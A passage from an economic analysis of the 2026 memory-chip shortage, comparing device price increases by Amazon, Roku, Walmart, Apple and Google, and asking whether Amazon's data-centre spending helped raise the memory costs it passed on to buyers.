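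Memory would have to become much cheaper to justify a return to the old prices. If DRAM and flash prices both halved from their second-quarter levels, the memory in a 4K Max would still cost about $15 more than in April 2025. Amazon could then cut the $84.99 list price by roughly $10 and keep the same dollar margin as before the shortage. It could also keep the list price and offer larger discounts, but then only people who buy during a sale would save money.

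## Other manufacturers: who raised prices and who did not

Walmart, Apple and Roku had already raised the prices of competing devices when Amazon raised its own on 21 August, and Google followed ten days later. This timing fits well with memory costs being the cause, since similar products contain similar chips and their makers' costs should have risen at about the same time. The size of the increases fits less well, because some companies raised prices by much less than their memory costs had risen and others by more.

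### The closest rivals

The table below gives US list prices. The Roku prices come from The Next Web's *Roku raises streaming device prices by up to 60 percent*, the Walmart prices from Cord Cutters News' *Walmart is Making Cord Cutting More Expensive with New Price Hikes*, and the Google TV Streamer prices from Li (2026), *Google TV Streamer gets $50 price increase*. The Apple TV prices come from Digital Trends' *Google TV Streamer gets a $50 price hike*, and the prices of the two speakers come from The Next Web.

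| Device | When (2026) | Old price | New price | Rise | Rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Onn HD Stick | before June | $14.88 | $19.88 | $5 | 33.6 |
| Walmart Onn 4K Box | before June | $19.88 | $24.88 | $5 | 25.2 |
| Walmart Onn 4K Plus | before June | $29.88 | $39.88 | $10 | 33.5 |
| Apple TV 4K (Wi-Fi) | June | $129 | $199 | $70 | 54.3 |
| Apple HomePod mini | June | $99.99 | $129 | $29 | 29.0 |
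| Roku Streaming Stick | July | $30 | $40 | $10 | 33.3 |
| Roku Streaming Stick Plus | July | $40 | $60 | $20 | 50.0 |
| Roku Streaming Stick 4K | July | $50 | $80 | $30 | 60.0 |
| Roku Ultra | July | $100 | $150 | $50 | 50.0 |
| Roku Streambar SE (soundbar) | July | $100 | $150 | $50 | 50.0 |
| Google TV Streamer | 31 August | $99.99 | $149.99 | $50 | 50.0 |
| Google Home Speaker | unchanged in August | $99.99 | $99.99 | $0 | 0 |

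Without the soundbar, the median price increase for competitors' nine streaming devices is 50%, slightly more than the 40% for Amazon's five Fire TV models. The Echo Dot's 60% increase looks more unusual compared with those of the other two speakers.

Roku and Google gave much the same reason as Amazon. A Roku executive blamed AI-driven shortages of memory and other components, according to The Desk's *Roku raises prices of streaming devices, ongoing memory shortage blamed* (2026). Marshall reported in *The Google TV Streamer just got a huge price hike* that Google cited "rising component costs". Cord Cutters News linked Walmart's increases to memory and possibly tariffs, but quoted no explanation from Walmart.

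Google, like Amazon, did not announce its increase. Pocket-lint contrasted Amazon with Roku, which it said had announced its increases in advance, but The Desk found Roku's new prices already in place, and Roku confirmed them only afterwards.

Google and Amazon made opposite choices about which prices to raise. *Google TV Streamer just got a 50% price hike* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Google raised the prices of some Nest cameras and doorbells along with the TV Streamer. In August, Google's speaker still cost $99.99. Amazon raised the prices of most of its speakers but not its Ring cameras and doorbells. Both companies' cameras and speakers need memory, so chip costs are unlikely to be the only reason for either choice.

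The Home Speaker had been on sale only since June. Google may already have been covering its memory costs at $99.99, or accepting a thin margin to get a new product into homes. Amazon's closest equivalent by price, the Echo Dot Max, had also cost $99.99 until August. Google took 20% off the Home Speaker in Black Friday week, Kellen (2026) reported in *Here's 20% Off the New Google Home Speaker*.

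### Britain and Spain

Roku and Google at first raised prices only in the United States, while Amazon raised them in Germany and Britain within days. In early August, Roku's three sticks still had British list prices of £29.99, £39.99 and £49.99, according to Cord Busters' *Roku’s Summer Streaming Deals Are Here, With One Catch*. The £39.99 Streaming Stick Plus was the same price at the end of the month, half the new price of Amazon's Fire TV Stick 4K Plus. Google's TV Streamer still cost €119 in Spain in early September, according to Infobae's *Google encarece su dispositivo para streaming* (2026). Google's Home Speaker cost £99.99 in Britain in November, based on the price of a pair in T3's *I just found a rare Black Friday deal*.

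British buyers nonetheless paid more for a Roku stick in the summer sale than at Easter. The price of the Streaming Stick 4K rose 25%, from £35.99 to £44.99, and the prices of the other two sticks rose about 10%. Cord Busters suggests that Roku had less room for discounts, and that the sticks on British shelves were built before the worst of the shortage.

Market position may also affect pricing. Roku devices made up 43% of US streaming player purchases in the first quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Parks Associates, cited by The Desk. In Britain, Roku is less well known than Fire TV and has more to gain from being the cheaper option.

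Tariffs are unlikely to be the reason for Roku's price increase, even though it was confined to the US. Roku's devices business made a profit of $26.9 million in the second quarter, helped by a refund of tariffs paid over the previous year, according to TheWrap's *Roku Q2 Profit Jumps 1,464% With Fox Acquisition Looming*. Roku raised its prices just after that quarter ended.

Some smaller companies raised British prices. Manhattan, which makes television set-top boxes, raised the price of its Aero box from £69.99 to £89.99 and blamed demand from AI data centres. Netgem raised the price of its Pleio box from £99 to £119.88 two months after it went on sale in late 2025, according to GB News' *First-of-its-kind Freely box hit with price rise just two months after release*.

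### Computers, phones and consoles

Prices of larger devices rose by more dollars but usually by smaller percentages. Apple raised the basic iPad from $349 to $449 and the MacBook Neo laptop from $599 to $699, according to BGR, which also reports that Samsung added $220 to a 512GB Galaxy tablet and $450 to a top-end laptop. Microsoft raised the Xbox Series X from $650 to $800 and Sony added $100 to $150 to the PlayStation 5, according to Consumer Reports. Some companies also changed what they sold. Apple dropped the $599 version of its Mac Mini desktop, Microsoft stopped selling the Xbox with 2 terabytes of storage, and Dell, HP, Lenovo and Asus either raised prices or reduced the memory in their machines. Amazon has less room to cut memory in a device that has only half a gigabyte of DRAM.

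### Memory costs and price increases

The table below estimates the extra memory cost of rival devices from the same low and high chip prices as for Amazon's.

| Device | DRAM | Storage | Estimated extra memory cost | Price increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onn HD Stick | 1.5GB | 8GB | $14–24 | $5 |
| Onn 4K Box | 2GB | 8GB | $18–31 | $5 |
| Onn 4K Plus | 2GB | 16GB | $20–35 | $10 |
| HomePod mini | 1GB | 32GB | $14–32 | $29 |
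| Google TV Streamer | 4GB | 32GB | $39–71 | $50 |
| Roku Streaming Stick | 0.5GB | not included | $4–11 | $10 |
| Roku Streaming Stick Plus | 1GB | not included | $8–13 | $20 |
| Roku Streaming Stick 4K | 1GB | not included | $8–13 | $30 |

Walmart passed on half or less of the estimated cost, even using the low estimates. The price increases on the HomePod mini and the TV Streamer are within the estimated range. The prices of Roku's two more expensive sticks rose by more than their DRAM can explain. The sticks also contain some storage, but the 4K stick's storage cost would have had to rise by about $17 to explain the rest, almost twice the high estimate for 16GB.

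The two Roku sticks have the same processor and amount of DRAM, according to Cord Busters, yet one went up by $20 and the other by $30. Amazon's Fire TV Cube and 4K Max show the same mismatch. Memory costs can explain why all these companies raised prices, but each company also decided how much of those costs to recover from each product.

### Why the timing and amounts differ

Inventory and supply contracts can delay an increase in costs. Roku warned in April that memory might cost it more in the second half of the year, according to TheWrap's *Roku Raises 2026 Outlook*. The timing suggests that Roku had cheaper chips or products to use up first. Retailers had inventory too, and when Roku changed its list prices, Best Buy and Amazon planned to keep selling its devices at the old prices until they needed to restock. Amazon was still selling Google's TV Streamer for about $100 after Google's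 own store had raised the price to $150.

Roku raised prices by up to 60% in July. In May, its chief executive, Anthony Wood, had told investors that the shortage was "generally great for our business" because Roku used less memory than its competitors and could switch between types. Using less memory reduces the added cost per device, but a $30 streaming stick has very little profit to absorb it.

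Apple expects to make money when it sells a device, while Walmart, Roku, Google and Amazon can benefit from selling a cheap streaming stick at a loss if it brings in advertising, subscriptions or other purchases.

### Why a company that sells at a loss would raise prices

Amazon has long sold devices cheaply and tried to earn money afterwards through e-books, advertising, subscriptions and shopping. In 2012 Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, told the BBC that Amazon sold Kindles at cost. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that the devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Amazon does not publish separate results for devices, so its accounts do not show whether the business still loses money.

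Suppose a streaming stick costs $50 to make and sells for $35, but brings in another $40 of profit over the following years. Amazon ends up $25 ahead. If memory adds $20 to the cost, Amazon is only $5 ahead, and if it adds $30, Amazon loses $5 on every stick.

Amazon would not have to be losing money overall before it raised the price, however. Its total profit is:

(price − cost + later income) × number sold

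In the simplest textbook case, sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, and rivals do not react. When costs rise, the most profitable response is to raise the price by half the cost increase, however large the later income is. The later income gives Amazon a reason to start from a lower price, but it still has a reason to adjust that price when costs change. A price increase from such a company therefore shows that its costs or strategy changed, but gives little indication of how much.

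Roku's accounts are more helpful, because Roku has a similar business model and publishes results for its devices. During the supply problems of 2022, it absorbed higher costs "to insulate consumers from price increases", according to its *3Q22 Shareholder Letter* (2022), and its gross margin on players fell by 4 percentage points. Roku raised prices in 2026, but TheWrap's *Roku Q3 Profit, Revenue Soar on Higher Media & Entertainment Ad Spending* reports that its devices business still lost $48.6 million on revenue of $193.7 million in the third quarter because of memory costs.

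That means Roku spent about $1.25 for every dollar of devices it sold. The figures include some sales at the old prices and Roku's own-brand televisions, so they do not show the loss on a single streaming stick. But they are strong evidence that the cost increase was real and large. Roku raised prices even though advertising and subscriptions brought in $697.1 million of gross profit in the same quarter, enough to cover the loss.

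A chip shortage can also lead a company to raise prices even when it can afford the extra cost. Srikanth Jagabathula, a pricing researcher at New York University, argues that Apple could absorb the extra cost but could not get more chips than suppliers had available. He describes the higher price as a way to reduce demand to the number of devices a company can make (Jagabathula, 2026, *NYU Stern pricing expert*).

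That argument doesn't fit Amazon's Fire TV sticks well, because a company short of sticks would have little reason to sell them for $16 on Black Friday. The argument fits the basic Kindle better, since buyers paid the full $40 increase even in that sale, but competition could also explain the difference. BGR notes that Kindles have a powerful position in their market, whereas a shopper who finds a Fire TV stick too expensive can easily buy a Roku or an Onn.

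### Sale prices and sales

Amazon and Roku both raised list prices sharply, but Roku passed more of the increase on to Black Friday buyers. The basic Roku stick cost $19.99, up 25% from $15.99 a year earlier, and the Ultra cost $89.99, up 29% from $69.99 (Finn, 2026, *Roku's Black Friday 2026 Deals Start Nov. 19*). Amazon's Fire TV Stick HD and Fire TV Cube cost no more than in the same sale a year earlier.

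Amazon undercut Roku in the Black Friday sale. Tom's Guide's *15 Black Friday streaming device deals I’d buy with my own money* lists the new Fire TV Stick 4K at $19 and a Roku 4K stick at $34, although both had list prices of about $60. Roku was still using its July list prices in early December, according to The Streamable's *Check out these great holiday deals on Roku streaming players* (2026).

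The effect on unit sales is less clear. Roku's devices revenue grew by 33% in the third quarter, but television sales and higher prices could both have contributed, so the number of sticks sold may have risen or fallen. Player sales had already dropped in the first quarter, before the price increase.

In the spring, Roku forecast about $535 million of devices revenue for 2026. It had taken in $445 million by the end of September, which leaves about $90 million for the last quarter. That is less than half the third-quarter figure and oddly low for the Christmas season. Because the forecast was made months earlier, it is weak evidence that Roku expected sales to collapse.

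The research firm IDC forecast that in 2026 the average PC price would rise 18.3% and shipments would fall 11.3%, according to Jagabathula. Spending on PCs would still rise about 5%. IDC attributes the fall in shipments to limited production, so the forecast does not show how many buyers the higher prices put off. It is also a poor guide to Echo or Fire TV sales, because people replace a $1,000 laptop and buy a $40 streaming stick for different reasons.

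### A common cause and a common excuse

The other makers' price increases support Amazon's claim that memory became much more expensive, but they are weaker evidence that Amazon raised prices only as much as it needed to. When every company has the same explanation, each can raise prices by more than its costs rose, with less risk that customers will blame it.

A competitor's price increase also makes it safer for a company to raise its own prices, regardless of costs. In early July, the Fire TV Stick 4K Max cost $10 more than the Roku Streaming Stick 4K. After Roku's increase, it cost $20 less than the Roku. Amazon could then add $25 and still be only $5 above Roku, half the original gap.

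The prices of Google's TV Streamer and the Roku Ultra both rose from about $100 to $150 over the summer. The two companies may have faced similar costs, or Google may have raised its price because it saw that Roku was charging $150. Roku's quarterly loss is better evidence than either price that costs rose, because a company that merely used the shortage as an excuse would have expected its devices to become more profitable.

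## Amazon's accounts: the $220 billion plan and the device prices

Amazon raised its 2026 capital expenditure plan from about $200 billion to about $220 billion on 30 July and increased device prices three weeks later. The timing alone does not establish that the higher spending plan caused the price increases.

### What Amazon told investors in July

In February, Amazon said it would invest about $200 billion in 2026, citing demand for its existing services and new opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites. Most of the money goes to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, which rents out computing power from Amazon's data centres.

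Press accounts differ on how much of the extra $20 billion was for memory. Fortune (2026) attributes the whole increase to memory costs, and The Next Web only part of it. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, gives memory as the main reason. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026) cites other data centre components as well as memory.

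The call transcript, Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), best supports Fortune's version. Jassy said "the higher cost of memory" was pushing the number up and named no other cause, but he gave no breakdown and did not say that memory accounted for the whole increase. Later in the call, when an analyst asked about rising component costs, he mentioned hard drives as well as memory and solid-state drives.

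Jassy also said that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and that he expected the same in 2027. Customers had already reserved most of the capacity for 2027 and some for 2028. Nobody on the call brought up device prices.

### The third quarter

The table below compares the two quarters. Most figures come from the results releases, Amazon (2026) for the second quarter and Amazon (2026) for the third. The backlog and capital expenditure figures come from the July call for the second quarter and from 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, for the third. The backlog is the value of contracts customers have signed for future services. Free cash flow is the cash left from operations after capital expenditure.

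| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS revenue | $42.2bn | $46.0bn |
| AWS growth from a year earlier | 37% | 39% |
| AWS operating income | $16.6bn | $17.8bn |
| AWS backlog | $496bn | $578bn |
| Amazon's capital expenditure | $53.1bn | $75.9bn |
| Amazon's free cash flow, previous 12 months | −$7.6bn | −$42.4bn |

According to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, Jassy told investors in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which works out to roughly 6,200 a day.

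Jassy kept the $220 billion forecast, but it looks low. Amazon had spent about $172 billion by the end of September, so to meet the forecast it would have to spend $48 billion in the last quarter, 37% less than in the third. Jassy expected Amazon to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Press coverage of the October results focused on cash and cloud growth, and offered no new estimate of memory costs and no further explanation of the device prices.

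### Why the $20 billion did not cause the device increases

The amounts involved make it implausible that Amazon raised device prices to pay for AI. At an extra $30 each, Amazon would have to sell 667 million devices to raise $20 billion. For comparison, Roku forecast about $535 million in total devices revenue for 2026.

Amazon also had much larger sources of money. Its operations generated $161.4 billion in cash in the year to June, and it raised $67 billion in long-term debt in the first half of 2026.

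By Jassy's account, the extra $20 billion is a result of the memory shortage and pays for higher prices, not for more servers than Amazon had planned. It also seems to have come too late to explain the August device prices, because Amazon had probably bought the memory in the devices it sold that month before it announced the new figure.

A weaker version of the argument is harder to rule out: Amazon's management may have become less willing to let the devices business earn so little as free cash flow turned negative. There is no direct evidence of this, and Amazon could certainly have kept absorbing the cost. If it sold 50 million devices a year, an illustrative figure, and memory added $20 to the cost of each, the total would be $1 billion a year. That is less than 4% of the $27.5 billion in operating income Amazon earned in the second quarter alone.

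On the July call, Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, also reported about $600 million in tariff refunds. He said Amazon had absorbed most of its tariff costs and would use the refunds to keep investing in low prices, except where it owed the money to particular customers. That sum would cover $20 of extra memory cost on 30 million devices. Amazon's statement that it had absorbed memory costs for as long as it could therefore makes sense only if the company had decided how much its devices business should earn.

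### How much of a cloud budget goes on memory

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND flash will account for 47% of large cloud providers' total capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Deloitte (2026) puts their share of the providers' data centre investment much lower, at roughly 30% in 2026 and 36% in 2027.

For illustration, 47% of Amazon's $220 billion is $103 billion, and 30% is $66 billion. These are not estimates of what Amazon pays for memory. If the industry averages are right, both figures are probably too high, because the plan also covers robots and satellites, which need far less memory than servers.

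These estimates suggest that higher memory prices alone could explain the $20 billion increase. If they did, and Amazon bought the amount of memory it had planned in February, its memory bill would have risen 24%, from $83 billion to $103 billion, using TrendForce's estimate of memory's share of spending, or 43%, from $46 billion to $66 billion, using Deloitte's. TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise 58–63% in the second quarter alone. Amazon's bill could have risen by less than that because it had already allowed for some of the increase in February, or because long-term agreements protected it.

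The dates of the estimates may explain much of the gap between them. Deloitte took its shares from an April analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, while TrendForce published its estimate on 25 August. If memory starts at 30% of a budget and its price rises by a multiple *k*, with everything else unchanged, its new share is:

0.30*k* ÷ (0.70 + 0.30*k*)

The share reaches 47% when *k* is about 2.1. TrendForce's forecasts for the second and third quarters together imply that DRAM prices rose to 1.8 or 1.9 times their first-quarter level. That would bring the share close to 47%, but only if the April analysis included none of the increase, which is unlikely because TrendForce had published its second-quarter forecast in March.

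The two estimates may also cover different companies, or treat the HBM inside an AI processor differently. The difference between total capital expenditure and data centre investment does not explain the gap. Data centres are only part of the total, so measuring memory against them should make Deloitte's percentage higher than TrendForce's.

TrendForce expects cloud providers' total capital expenditure to rise by 50% in 2027, and memory's share of it to rise from 47% to 68%. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 goes on things other than memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, of which $48 would go on those things. Spending on buildings, processors, power and networking would therefore fall by 9% during a construction boom. This is hard to reconcile with Jassy's account of demand, and is a reason to treat the 68% as a high estimate.

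Deloitte puts memory at about a quarter of the parts cost of high-end AI server racks, and servers at about 60% of the cost of an AI data centre. Multiplying the two gives 15%, half of Deloitte's own 30% figure. The difference could be memory in storage systems and general-purpose servers, or the rack figure could reflect older prices.

### Why a cloud business can outbid a speaker maker

AWS can pay more for memory because each server brings in far more money than a speaker and because customers are waiting. AWS's 37% growth is a sign of that demand, but growth alone would not cover the cost of expensive chips.

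Jassy told investors that Amazon recovers the cost of its servers and networking equipment in a little less than three years on average. The servers last at least five or six years, and customers commit to most of the AI capacity for at least five years. If memory is a quarter of a server's cost and doubles in price, the server costs 25% more. At the same annual income, a server that would have paid for itself in three years would take three years and nine months. That would leave more than a year of a five-year contract to make a profit.

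Amazon can absorb much less of the extra cost on an Echo Dot, because it has to recover that cost from one cheap sale or from whatever the owner spends later.

A memory shortage also costs Amazon more in AWS than in devices. If a speaker is out of stock, Amazon loses a small sale. But it starts spending on a data centre about two years before it can put servers in it, so a shortage of one component can leave an expensive building earning nothing.

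AWS can pass on some of the cost as well. Jassy said new contracts take component costs into account, although customers with existing contracts keep their agreed prices. AWS's operating margin was 39% in the second quarter, compared with 7.9% for Amazon's North American segment and 4.1% for its international one. Those two segments cover much more than devices, including the online shops, so their margins are only a rough guide to what Amazon earns on a speaker.

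The shortage raises costs for cloud providers too, despite their high margins. Nvidia's largest customers learned in August that servers with its AI chips would cost over 15% more, according to The Next Web. They can absorb such an increase more easily than a company selling $50 speakers.

### Whether Amazon buys memory for both together

Amazon has not said whether it negotiates memory chip purchases for its servers and devices together. The July results release lists memory chips among company-wide supply risks, but that does not show how Amazon buys them.

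Buying memory for servers and devices together would make some sense, because a company spending tens of billions of dollars on server memory might be able to insist on a supply of small chips for Kindles. But the big memory makers have been phasing out those chips, and Amazon's device manufacturers might buy some of the memory themselves.

If Amazon does buy memory for both together, its devices business might pay less than the market average. In that case, the earlier estimates of extra memory cost would be too high, and the price increases would be even harder to explain by memory costs alone.

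### Whether Amazon helped to make memory expensive

Two accounts connect the spending plan to the device prices. In one, memory became expensive and Amazon paid more for it for both its data centres and its devices. In the other, Amazon's purchases for its data centres helped make memory expensive. The accounts are compatible, because Amazon could have helped cause the shortage and then paid higher prices as a result.

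The case against Amazon has four premises:

1. Cloud providers compete with device makers for the same memory factories.
2. Amazon accounts for a large share of cloud providers' demand.
3. That demand raised the price of the memory in cheap devices.
4. Higher memory prices raised the cost of Amazon's devices.

The claim about competition for factories is the best supported. TrendForce and Counterpoint describe manufacturers moving production from consumer chips to server memory, and Deloitte reports the same shift for DRAM and flash.

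Amazon also accounts for a large share of cloud spending. In April, the four biggest cloud providers expected to spend about $725 billion in total, and Amazon's plan, then $200 billion, was 28% of that. Deloitte's wider group will spend more than $1 trillion in 2026, so Amazon's $220 billion is at most 22% of that group's spending. Microsoft cut its own plan from $175 billion to $170 billion in October.

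But Amazon's share of spending may differ from its share of memory purchases, and its share of spending seems to have fallen during the shortage. Amazon's capital expenditure is due to rise by 72% in 2026, from $128 billion, while TrendForce expects cloud providers' total to rise by 98%. Other companies therefore account for a larger share of the growth in spending than of the spending itself.

Good evidence indicates that cloud demand raises consumer memory prices, but the size of the effect is unclear because the price surveys do not separate it from the effects of the shortage's other causes.

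The last premise holds for every device, but the extra cost explains the Fire TV stick's price increase much better than the Echo Dot's.

Together, the premises support the claim that Amazon contributed to the cost increase it later passed on. The $20 billion is relevant because, by Jassy's account, Amazon responded to higher memory prices by raising its budget instead of cutting its orders. When large buyers do that, prices have to rise further before other buyers cut their purchases enough for demand to match supply.

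### If Amazon alone had bought less

The effect of Amazon's purchases depends on how much of the world's memory it buys. Deloitte cites industry figures of $230 billion in memory sales for 2025 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. If 2026 sales are midway between the two, at about $615 billion, and Amazon's memory bill is $66–103 billion, its purchases would be 11–17% of the market.

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Assume that factories cannot increase output in the short run, so prices adjust until buyers want exactly what is available. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers react. At 0.2, a 10% price increase reduces orders by about 2%. Then:

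new price ÷ old price = (1 − share of demand removed)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

The table uses a 15% share for Amazon and two assumed elasticities. The dollar amounts are the price change multiplied by the cost of the memory in a Fire TV Stick 4K Max, about $41 at second-quarter prices.

| Case | Demand removed | Fall in price (elasticity 0.2) | Fall in price (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys a tenth less, and its cloud customers do not go elsewhere | 1.5% | 7% ($3) | 3% ($1) |
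| Amazon buys none, and other cloud providers replace nine tenths of its demand | 1.5% | 7% ($3) | 3% ($1) |
| Amazon buys none, and its cloud customers do not go elsewhere | 15% | 56% ($23) | 28% ($11) |

Amazon raised the stick's list price by $25. A modest cut in its memory purchases would have saved buyers very little of that. Only buying no memory at all could have made a large difference, and only if Amazon's customers had not rented the same computing from another company.

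Other companies would probably have bought most of the memory chips if Amazon had not. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI companies, have made multi-year commitments to use Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and would still need computing if Amazon did not provide it. TrendForce's base-case forecast for DRAM also assumes that some cloud providers will take up most of what others stop ordering.

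The replacement would not have been immediate or complete, however, because other cloud providers also need buildings and power, and a data centre takes about two years to prepare. Amazon has also probably added to the total demand for memory by investing in Anthropic, which buys a large amount of computing. Amazon's second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from that investment.

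Microsoft and Google could also argue that buying less on their own would have changed little, and each cloud provider would then bear almost no responsibility for a shortage that they mostly caused together. The table helps estimate what Amazon could have changed on its own, but Amazon's share of the big four's planned spending, a little over a quarter, is a better measure of its part in their combined effect.
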